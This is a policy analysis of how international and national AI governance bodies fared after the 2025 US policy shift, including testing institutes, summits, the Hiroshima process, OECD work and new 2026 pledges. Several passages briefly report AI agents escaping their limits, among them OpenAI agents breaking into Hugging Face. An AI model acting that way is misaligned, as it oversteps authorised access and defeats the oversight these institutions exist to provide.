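The reports give outsiders a free public account of how a company says it manages risk. Researchers can compare that account with later behaviour, and smaller firms can copy useful practices. But the questions are about practices, so a reader may learn that a company tests its models for dangerous abilities without learning how the latest model performed. Reports from UK AISI, and from the American institute before it largely stopped publishing, are much better sources for test results.

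The answers are also hard to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP, from a Mexican university, recommends more structured guidance and more openness about auditing, so that readers can distinguish what companies have done from what they plan to do. It also found that only about half of the people who work on AI or have a stake in it knew of the framework, and their knowledge was often shallow. Few customers will reward a company for reporting if they have never heard of the framework.

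Even so, the system has more substance than a declaration without follow-up, because it has rules, deadlines and staff, and companies have to publish their answers.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not list the OECD, GPAI or the G7. It followed an 11-month State Department review of the intergovernmental organisations the United States belonged to.

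The administration was willing to leave bodies that work on related subjects. Its withdrawal list includes the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments defend human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. It also includes the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, and the UN's climate convention. Given such a broad review, the administration probably stayed in the OECD deliberately. That decision may not be final, because Trump wrote that his review "remains ongoing".

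Continued membership is also weak evidence of American support for the OECD's work on AI. The OECD deals with trade, tax, education and many other subjects, and a government may stay for any of them. McCalla's explanation of NATO applies too, since an institution is harder to abandon when it is part of a much wider relationship. The United States can also reject one OECD product and remain a member. On his first day back in office, Trump declared that the OECD's global tax deal had no force in the United States, but he took no such step against the AI Principles.

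The best evidence of continued American involvement comes from the G7. Its ministers worked with the OECD as a "knowledge partner" in Montréal in December 2025 (G7, 2025) and again in Paris. It is harder to tell how much American officials contribute to the OECD's own meetings on AI.

### Why the Hiroshima process was worth keeping

Japan has been the most consistent government backer of the Hiroshima process. At least seven of the first 19 organisations to report were Japanese. In February 2026, Japan's communications ministry, the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys held a session on the reporting system at the New Delhi summit, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. A "Friends Group" of supporting countries has also grown, and it announced an action plan in March. Japan's support fits the realist expectation that work continuing without Washington's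 leadership will have another capable state behind it.

The United States also had little to gain by ending the process. Participation was voluntary for American companies, and nobody could fine them for what they wrote. Some had already spent time on it and might prefer one international questionnaire to several national ones. By 2025, G7 governments were presenting the code mainly as a way to increase trust and adoption, which helped make it compatible with American policy.

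The OECD's staff then gave the Hiroshima process a better chance of continuing from one G7 presidency to the next. The process is one of the better examples of an international AI institution surviving the policy shift, since it continued after Washington had turned against codes of conduct in general. But it is a fairly easy test of whether such institutions could survive, because it is voluntary and requires so little of the United States.

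| Measure | Hiroshima process, by early December 2026 | OECD AI work, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal survival | Strong: ministers reaffirmed it in May 2026 | Strong: the Principles remain, and GPAI's work continues inside the OECD |
| Membership | Fairly strong: the United States still attends, but leaders ignored the process at Evian | Strong on paper: the United States remains a member |
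| Money and staff | Weak on its own: it depends on the OECD | Fairly strong: it has permanent staff, a committee and a working party |
| Output | Fairly strong: 25 reports in the first round and a revised system | Strong: it runs the reporting system and produces policy research and tools |
| Access to AI models | Does not apply, because it does not test models | Does not apply, because it does not test models |
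| Fidelity to purpose | Partial: the code remains, but attention has moved towards smaller firms and adoption | Strong: the Principles have always combined innovation with trust |

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have more influence over the agenda than it had at Kananaskis or Evian. It could leave the Hiroshima process out of the ministers' texts as well, or use it to promote American AI as trustworthy. The OECD can keep collecting reports in either case, though persuading companies to send them would be harder if the G7 lost interest.

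## What ended, and what was built instead?

The institutions discussed so far are well known, and all still exist in some form. Choosing famous cases could easily have produced this result, because people soon stop writing about arrangements that lapse. Wallander admitted a similar weakness in her study of NATO, which included no case of collapse.

A fairer test includes both the arrangements the United States dropped after January 2025 and the bodies governments have created since then. If adapting an old institution is usually easier than building a new one, governments should have created few new bodies to do similar work.

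### Reporting duties: cancelled, then partly rebuilt

President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that probably no public model had reached when Biden signed the order. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report them too.

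Biden created these duties without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents demand information from industry. The Commerce Department started collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. It had not finished the rule when Trump ended the duties by revoking Biden's order in January 2025.

Less than 17 months later, the administration wanted early information about powerful models after all. Some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order are similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shows how its system differs from Biden's.

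| | Duties under the 2023 order | Framework under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary, with mandatory licensing ruled out |
| Models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those the NSA's director selects, using classified tests of cyber ability |
| What the government receives | Written reports from developers | Access to the model, up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners |
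| Lead agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |

The newer system has some advantages. Officials can examine a model themselves, and the NSA can include a dangerous model even if its developer used little computing power to train it. But developers can refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the June order and a related security memorandum as signs of a more cautious approach. The administration did not present its approach as a return to Biden's policy. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still listed the elimination of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as an achievement.

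### The testing taskforce: absorbed

On 20 November 2024, the same week as the Network's first meeting, the Commerce Department announced a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. The American institute chaired the taskforce. The other members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. They contributed their own experts and laboratories, so the taskforce needed little more than an agreement to work together.

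Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not dissolve the taskforce, and in 2025 Lutnick directed the institute to keep working with most of the same agencies. It is unclear whether the taskforce still meets under its own name. But the institute continued joint testing as part of its ordinary work, so the taskforce is better described as absorbed than cancelled.

In 2024 the institute led the taskforce and the NSA was a member. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA is now one of the lead agencies, and the director of NIST is only one of several officials they consult. The two sides still work together, and they issued joint guidance in October.

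### The Council of Europe convention: signed and left unused

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention took far more effort to produce than either of the American arrangements. The Council's members negotiated it from 2022 to 2024 with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States. Governments that join must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom over how to deal with private companies, as American negotiators had wanted.

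The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. A signature obliges a government not to undermine a treaty while it decides whether to join, but joining requires ratification. The Trump administration could therefore stay out of the convention without renouncing the signature, and it does not appear to have formally renounced it or sought ratification. The January 2026 withdrawal list omits the convention, although it includes the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body.

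For the United States, this case counts against the persistence claim, because it let its part in the convention lapse even though it would find it hard to get another treaty like it. Other governments did not follow. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. The convention can also take effect without American support, since it needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

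### Six bodies that look new

| Body | Members | Purpose | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who do not represent their governments | Review the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year | General Assembly resolution |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members, with companies and others taking part | Discuss AI governance once a year | The same resolution |
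| Pax Silica | The United States and partners including Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | Secure the minerals, energy, chips and computing that AI needs | Non-binding declaration |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | Have developers police their own models | Voluntary agreement |
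| Super Intelligence Force | Four federal officials lead it | Coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI | Presidential task force |
| Super Intelligence Security Center | NSA staff | Protect the AI used in national security systems and by defence companies | Office within the NSA |

### The UN goes ahead without Washington

UN members agreed on the idea of a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, while Biden was president, so neither was a reaction to the 2025 shift. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. The United States was openly opposed by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, whose delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. More than 70 countries did not vote, so the result is better evidence of American isolation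 than of enthusiasm for the panel.

The panel overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report, since both have independent scientists review evidence for governments. UN members could in principle have asked Britain to expand the report instead. But Britain runs the report, and most governments had no part in founding it. The panel answers to an assembly where every UN member has a seat, which gives it a legitimacy the report cannot easily acquire. The panel also covers a wider range of subjects, though not military uses of AI.

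Every UN member can attend the dialogue, whereas the host of each AI summit decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The UN kept costs down by holding the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 alongside AI for Good, its existing summit. AI for Good began in 2017 and drew a record number of visitors in 2026, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026).

The panel is hard to explain with simple versions of realism, because the world's strongest state opposed it and could not stop it. But China, another powerful state, supported the panel and has long wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. The United States also had little to withhold, since the panel's reviewers don't need unreleased American models the way a testing institute does.

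### Nine governments reuse the older institutions

A declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 is much better evidence that international AI institutions survived. The signatories were nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan but not the United States, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments and the G7's Evian meeting with laying the groundwork for cooperation. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, "building on existing frameworks", and see a role for the Network in making results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing materials. Developers promised ways to shut down models under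 their control, including during training.

The declaration covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which the last two summit declarations had omitted. The signatories were therefore using several old institutions to return to their original purpose, as Keohane would expect of governments that still share an interest in the work.

However, only four of the Network's ten members signed, and the list of companies omits Google, Meta and xAI. Much of the wording is also cautious. For example, governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents, and developers will support independent testing "as appropriate". The better test will be whether the shared collection appears and the Network gets more work.

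### Pax Silica does different work

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its members want to depend less on rivals, above all China, for the materials and equipment needed for AI. Japan's foreign ministry has also published the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which addresses many of the same issues. Its signatories seek "trusted collaboration" on minerals, energy, computing and chips.

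None of the AI institutions from before 2025 could easily have done this. The OECD and the G7 work on principles and conduct, while the Network tests models. The closest older body is the Minerals Security Partnership, which the Biden administration started in 2022 with many of the same allies. Pax Silica partly duplicates that group, which dealt only with minerals, but covers much more of the supply chain.

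Pax Silica fits the administration's preference for arrangements that the United States designs and others join. But it is weak evidence on whether international AI institutions survived, because it addresses a different problem from the institutions Washington had turned against.

### The companies promise again

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits. Its four parts are controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The one-page document sets no penalty for ignoring it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding".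 By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

The Biden White House had obtained very similar promises in July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies attack their models to find weaknesses. According to Fortune (2023), they also did not specify who would audit them or hold them to account.

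The companies intended to keep their 2023 commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. Congress had passed no such rules by September 2026, so the White House could have asked for additions to the commitments.

Some additions were useful. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a promise to monitor models' alignment as well as their abilities, and another to have an independent board committee review progress on the controls. But xAI was the only new signatory, since Nvidia had joined the earlier promises in a second round in September 2023. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not sign the new agreement. In the new text, companies mostly repeat to President Trump the promises made to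 Biden.

Other sponsors have done much the same. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted them. Anthropic and OpenAI had now joined three sets of promises in about ten weeks, including the Paris Declaration.

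### A task force without stated powers

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the companies signed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) names three co-leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

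The Force seems to duplicate work others in the government were already doing. Kratsios advised the president on AI policy, and Cairncross helped coordinate model testing, but neither is among the four leaders. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which contains the testing institute. Trump may have wanted someone with more authority over the intelligence agencies than a science adviser has.

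Trump did not say at the launch what powers the Force would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By November, the White House described it as formally established and said that Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The Force borrows senior officials from existing agencies and, for now, adds another layer of coordination. There is little sign yet that it has its own staff or testing methods.

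### An old NSA office with a new name

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center began as the AI Security Center, which General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced on 28 September 2023 (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). Even then it was partly a reorganisation, because it brought together the agency's existing work on AI security (U.S. Army, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*).

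The centre took its present name in the autumn of 2026, after Trump's order on terminology. On its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA still discusses where the centre "will be located", as if it had not opened. The agency defines the work as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", but it is mainly concerned with attackers who might corrupt, steal or manipulate a model.

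The NSA centre's responsibilities have grown. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump told the defence and energy secretaries and intelligence leaders to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, with the NSA acting through this centre. In October the centre helped to write guidance on AI agents that exceed their limits, which goes beyond protecting models from outsiders. NSA (2026) encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the guidance. The administration gave new work to an office from Biden's presidency instead of creating another one.

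The centre's place inside the NSA is less secure. In September 2026 the agency began replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", one of them for AI, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). It was then unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the centre.

### Which cases support the persistence claim?

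A case supports the claim if governments kept or adapted an existing institution after its founders' interests changed. It counts against the claim if they abandoned an institution that was hard to replace, or built a new one to do work the old one could have done.

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Against | The administration cancelled them, then built a voluntary system for similar purposes |
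| Testing taskforce | Weakly for | Joint testing continued inside the institute |
| Council of Europe convention | Against for the United States, for among other signatories | Washington ignored its signature, while other governments kept joining |
| UN panel and dialogue | Mixed | They overlap with older bodies but give every UN member a place |
| Paris Declaration | For | Governments built on the Network, the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments without the United States |
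| Pax Silica | Neither | It deals mainly with a different problem |
| Joint Commitment | Against | The 2023 promises were still in force and could have been extended |
| Super Intelligence Force | Weakly against | Other officials already coordinated AI policy |
| NSA centre | Weakly for | The administration reused it, but had never rejected its purpose |

The Paris Declaration is stronger evidence of survival than the NSA centre because its signatories had to act without the United States. The Joint Commitment is stronger evidence against survival than the end of the reporting duties. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order and had a political reason to cancel it. But by September 2026 he wanted much the same promises that the companies had made in 2023, and he still started again with a new document.

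## Does the cost of building explain what survived?

Ten of the AI arrangements discussed so far already existed when the 2025 shift began. If the persistence claim is right, the ones that were hardest to build should have lasted best, because governments would not want to repeat the work of building them.

| Arrangement | Cost of building | Legal form | Permanent staff | Dependence on the United States | Other uses | Outcome by early December 2026 |
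|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | Low: about $10 million a year | National office without a statute | Yes | Total | High | Converted: tests more, publishes little |
| UK AISI | Moderate: £100 million at first | National office without a statute | Yes | High for models, none for money | High | Close to full functional survival |
| The Network | Low: its members had their own offices | Joint statement | Almost none | Moderate | Moderate | Writes guidance, but rarely tests jointly |
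| Summit series | Low in money, higher in diplomacy | None | None | Low | Very high | Meets without its original subject |
| Hiroshima process | Low: about five months of G7 talks | Voluntary code | Borrowed from the OECD | Moderate | Moderate | Reporting continues, with more focus on adoption |
| OECD AI work | Moderate, on top of an existing organisation | Non-binding recommendation | Yes | Moderate | High | Functional survival |
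| Reporting duties of 2023 | Low: one order under an old law | Compulsory | Borrowed | Total | Low | Cancelled, then partly rebuilt |
| Testing taskforce | Very low | Agreement among agencies | Borrowed | Total | High | Still active in May 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | High: two years of talks | Treaty | Borrowed | Low | Low | Unused by the United States, still open to others |
| Company promises of 2023 | Low | Voluntary | None | High | Low | Passed over for a similar text |

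The evidence for the taskforce's outcome comes from NIST, which in May 2026 described the taskforce's members as giving regular feedback on the institute's tests. The taskforce therefore kept its own name at least until then.

### Cheap to build and cheap to keep

The effort and money spent on building an institution explain little about whether it survived. The convention took the most negotiation, but the United States left it unused. The summits, the Network and the Hiroshima process had small budgets and no treaty, and all three still exist.

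Low running costs are a simpler explanation for those three. A government spends little to send an adviser to a summit or attend the Network's meetings, so it can afford to keep doing so even if the institution would be easy to rebuild.

What each arrangement demanded of the United States is a better guide to its fate than the cost of building it. Washington cancelled the compulsory reporting duties and never ratified the convention, while most of what it stayed in is voluntary. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* similarly describes the American position after the New Delhi summit as a yes to voluntary coordination. The company promises of 2023 are an exception, since they were voluntary but did not survive, perhaps because President Trump wanted an agreement of his own.

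Staff and money are more closely related to how well an institution works than to whether it exists. UK AISI and the OECD have secure staff and budgets, and both still do most of their original work. The Network and the summits have neither, and they have lost more of their original work. This pattern resembles Debre and Dijkstra's finding about staff size, and neither shows which caused which.

Wallander's explanation also fits the evidence fairly well, since every arrangement with many other uses survived in some form. But nobody rated the adaptability of these institutions in January 2025, and an institution is easy to call adaptable after it has adapted.

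### Did American interests ever leave?

A realist could reply that the institutions had little to survive, because the United States never stopped wanting the useful ones. This is largely right for the American institute. The 2025 action plan called for tests of national security risks, and the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 fulfilled that pledge, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

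The administration also kept more of President Biden's approach than its speeches suggested. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* cites two budget office memoranda that require federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact AI" and reuse some language from the Biden years.

The reply is less convincing for work that Washington had dropped. UK AISI continued to study loss of control, and Japan and the OECD kept the Hiroshima reports going. Realists can answer that Britain and Japan are capable states with their own reasons to fund this work. But if any government that funds an institution counts as its strong backer, no surviving institution could count as evidence against the realist theory.

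The American order of June 2026 is hard for either side to explain, because it gave the lead on cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA instead of the institute. The Brennan Center, a legal policy organization, points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. A government that only wanted good tests, or only wanted to avoid paying for them twice, would have been unlikely to give CISA a leading role.

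Rivalry between officials is a more convincing explanation. According to Gizmodo, *The Wall Street Journal* called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

### Are staff, access and trust the real cost?

A testing office may be harder to replace than its small budget suggests. A new one would need specialists, early access to companies' models, and trust between testers in different countries, all of which take time to acquire even with enough money.

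Ten months after dismissing existential risk at the UN, Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit specialists who can test models because companies pay them far more. He agreed that the institute could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

There is some evidence that access is also hard to get. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits UK AISI's early access to the trust it had built with developers, and describes that access as greater than any other independent body has achieved. When Microsoft signed with both the American and British institutes in May 2026, it said that tests for national security risks need expertise "uniquely held" by such institutes and the agencies they work with (Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and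 Innovation*). Microsoft had good reason to praise its partners in the announcement, but it does plenty of testing itself and did not have to sign.

Other evidence suggests that access depends more on government influence than on trust. The American institute announced three new partners on a single day, when officials were alarmed and companies had good reason to cooperate. A new office backed by the same government might have got the same agreements. British testers had spent almost three years earning developers' trust, but one request from the White House interrupted their access.

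It is also unclear whether the expertise belongs to the institute or to a few people. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. If their knowledge moves with them, the institute itself may not be hard to replace, even though the officials are.

Several comparisons could settle this:

- **A new office's progress.** If the NSA-led process gets unreleased models and produces tests of similar quality without the institute's staff, the institute was cheap to replace.
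- **Australia's wait for access.** Its institute is new and its government has little influence over American developers. A long wait would suggest that access takes years to earn.
- **Joint work between strangers.** The American and British institutes published findings on Kimi K3 a week after its release. If two institutes with no shared history could do this as quickly, trust between testers would matter less than it seems.
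- **Staff records.** The persistence claim would be stronger if the specialists hired in 2024 wrote the tests of 2026.

### When did each institution recover?

Three changes increased American demand for AI testing after the 2025 shift. The first was worry about Chinese models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* cites data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, showing that Chinese models' weekly share of American use had stayed above 30% since February 2026, compared with an average of 11% a year earlier. The second came in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos proved so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to a limited group of organisations. The third came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

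| Institution | Low point | Signs of recovery | Link to renewed demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute | February to June 2025, and again from June 2026 | DeepSeek tests in September 2025, new partners in May 2026, guidance in October | Strong, but it began with China, before Mythos |
| UK AISI | September 2026, when it lost access to new American models | Access restored by 11 October | Unclear, since Washington gave no reason |
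| The Network | Second half of 2025, with no known joint exercise after July and the loss of its American chair | Shared conclusions in February 2026, guidance in July | Weak: the first output came before Mythos |
| Summit series | February 2025, when Britain and the United States refused to sign | Swiss bid in June 2025, New Delhi in February 2026 | None for safety: hosts wanted to discuss adoption |
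| Hiroshima process | June 2026, when G7 leaders left it out of their texts | Paris Declaration in November 2026 | Plausible |
| OECD AI work | None | None needed | None |

The American institute's first low point involved more than a change of name. According to the German Marshall Fund, NIST told its partner scientists in March 2025 to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Six months later the institute published its first DeepSeek evaluation. According to AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte told a House hearing in January 2026 that a forthcoming bill would formalise the institute. Both the evaluation and the hearing came before the alarm over Mythos.

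Mythos probably sped up the administration's testing agreements with developers. In July 2025 the administration promised to work with companies on testing, but it announced no new agreement with a major developer until May 2026. It then announced three at once, a day after reports that the White House was considering more oversight of new models (Axios).

But the same alarm helped cause the institute's second low point, when officials told it to stop publishing model reports amid concern that models like Mythos could help people with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Greater demand for testing therefore reduced the institute's independence even as it brought more work.

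The Hugging Face break-in brought the institute attention but little money. At the July hearing, held the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte cited the break-in as proof that the institute's work was urgent. That month the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. By November the institute still had no permanent director, and its budget had not grown.

### An idle institution, or interests that returned?

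When an institution recovers after demand for its work returns, governments may have been wise to keep it while they had little use for it, because they needed it later. Or they may just have wanted its work again, and would soon have built something similar if it had closed.

The American institute never stopped working, so it is not a clean test of idling. Still, a memo from spring 2025 recommending that officials keep the institute in case it was needed would support the first interpretation. But the early draft of its new mandate kept nearly all its duties, and the July plan gave it more, so officials seem to have wanted its tests at the time.

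Speed also helps to separate the two. Keeping existing institutes is valuable if they respond much faster than new bodies. The American institute could assess Kimi K3 within a week because it already had the tests. In August, about two months after Trump ordered it, officials finished the new framework for testing models before release, and the institute had a part in that framework. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that keeping the institute gave Washington a head start of months rather than years.

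The reporting duties come closest to a case where an institution closed and demand for it later returned. The administration had a voluntary replacement within 17 months. It didn't recover the power to require reports, but it had also ruled out mandatory licensing, so we can't tell how hard that power would have been to rebuild.

None of the ten institutions has been nearly inactive for several years and then become useful faster than a new body could. An institution that did so would be the strongest evidence for keeping idle ones. The summits might do this if a later host revives the work on thresholds for severe risk.

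### Who defended the American institute?

Organised groups supported the institute before Trump returned to office. In October 2024 ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group, led a letter asking Congress to establish the institute in law by the end of the year. They warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI. House and Senate committees had each approved a bipartisan bill to do this, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, but neither became law.

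After the inauguration, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged the new administration to work with Congress to continue the institute's scientific work. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, credited its survival to support from lawmakers, industry and the public (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He may have been right, but his group had campaigned for the institute and had an interest in believing the campaign worked.

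Companies had a clear motive to defend the Commerce Department's testing office, because an office that tests models but cannot block them gives developers useful information and some public reassurance at little risk. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to spend more on the department's testing and to add specialists in cybersecurity and biological weapons. He also asked Congress not to require approval before a company releases a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

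Republican senator Ted Budd cared more about publication. In a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross dated 26 June, he called the institute's staff a trusted resource for American developers and asked that they be allowed to publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office (2026)). He was open to a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with the institute. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have voted for Obernolte's proposal of $100 million a year.

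Some advocacy groups wanted much more than a stronger testing office. After the Hugging Face break-in, they used Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) to ask for a congressional investigation and complain that no binding safety standards applied to frontier developers. The groups and OpenAI could agree on more testing, but not on what the government should do with the results.

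This coalition was broad but had won little. Congress kept the institute's funding at $10 million for three years in a row and passed no law to protect it, and the coalition could not stop the White House from restricting the institute's reports. Its support may have made the institute embarrassing to close, which fits the explanation that institutions survive when other groups depend on them.

Most of the effort was also for the national office. The 2024 letter mentioned American leadership of multilateral work, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on international cooperation. But an American company doesn't need the Network to get most of what it wants from testing.

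### What analysts made of the American retreat

Doubts about the Network predate the 2025 shift. Just before the first meeting, *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024) described uncertainty about whether the Network could last under a president who had promised to revoke the order behind the American institute. It has lasted, though without the United States as chair.

The most pessimistic account comes from Chatham House, a British think tank, which in 2026 called cooperation on AI "near impossible". It blamed rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions, and companies with far more resources than their regulators. It thought a lasting system might emerge only after a crisis.

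The events of 2026 partly support this. The Joint Commitment and the Paris Declaration both followed alarming incidents that summer, and Keohane had also thought that crises could give rise to new institutions. But neither text is binding, so the incidents were not enough to produce the kind of system Chatham House had in mind.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. That description fits the Network's exercises, which seem to have stopped. But the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together three months after the paper appeared, so the withdrawal was not complete.

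Others think people exaggerate the retreat. The German Marshall Fund advised Europeans to present joint projects as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, privacy or children's safety instead of "AI safety". G7 ministers took a similar approach in May 2026, when they tied the Hiroshima process to innovation and adoption, and the United States went along.

This advice has a drawback, because changing the words can also change the work. *Position* (2026) notes that the two institutes' new names and the new summit titles had independent causes, but all moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. That describes the summits well, but it fits UK AISI less well, since the institute kept testing for those risks under its new name.

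Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a single international AI body would be premature and that many overlapping efforts suit such a fast-changing technology. If so, losing one institution should matter less, because others can take over part of its work. Each institution would then be easier to replace, and the whole group would be harder to destroy.

Keohane himself was worried. In *The End of the Long American Century*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay republished by Kritik Bakis, he and his long-standing co-author Joseph Nye argued that international order rests on a stable distribution of power, on norms and on institutions, and that the Trump administration had shaken all three. They did not discuss the AI institutions.

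Keohane and Nye's essay returns to an argument from their 1977 book, *Power and Interdependence*. When two countries depend on each other unequally, the one that depends less has more influence. They accepted that Trump understood this about trade, but thought he was wasting a second source of strength, the attraction that makes other countries want to follow the United States. Partners who come to see it as an "unreliable bully" may comply for now, but they will do so slowly and try to depend on it less.

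Both parts of the argument fit the British case. UK AISI needed American models more than the United States needed British tests, so it had to accept the interruption of September 2026. Two months later, Britain signed the Paris Declaration without the United States. But the signatories still wanted American developers to take part, so they had not become much less dependent on American models.

Unlike *After Hegemony*, the essay is about a still-powerful country that is damaging the order it built. Keohane and Nye feared that the resulting decline might not be temporary. In his last article, *The Future of American Soft Power*, Nye thought that restoring what Trump had destroyed would be possible but costly. This applies the persistence claim's main premise to American influence as a whole.

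### The limits of the test

The record is too short to settle the matter. Nye (2025) thought we might not know until 2029 whether Trump's attacks on institutions were the start of a long decline or another passing disruption. A new president will take office that January. If that president wants to cooperate on AI safety again, we will learn whether the existing institutions make it easier.

The ten cases also provide less evidence than ten independent cases would, because their outcomes are linked. The Network depends on UK AISI, and the Hiroshima process depends on the OECD. The American institute chaired the taskforce and supplied much of the Network's technical work. One decision in Washington or London can therefore change several results. The same few officials made many of the American decisions, so even the cases without these ties are not fully independent.

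The comparison also lacks an institution in which the United States lost all interest. The United States still wanted cyber and biological tests, influence over standards, and export customers. An institution that survived without serving any of these aims would be far better evidence, and the convention comes closest. It remains open to other governments, but they have not yet shown how much they will use it.

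The greatest danger is defining survival so broadly that no outcome would count as failure. All six of the best-known institutions survived if those that changed purpose always count, but only two, UK AISI and the OECD's AI work, kept their original purpose.

Conversion should therefore count as support for this explanation only if the old staff, methods and contacts would have been slow or expensive to replace. The American institute would count if its specialists and company agreements are hard to replace, but nobody has yet shown that they are. The summits probably wouldn't count, because a determined host could invite the same leaders to a new meeting.
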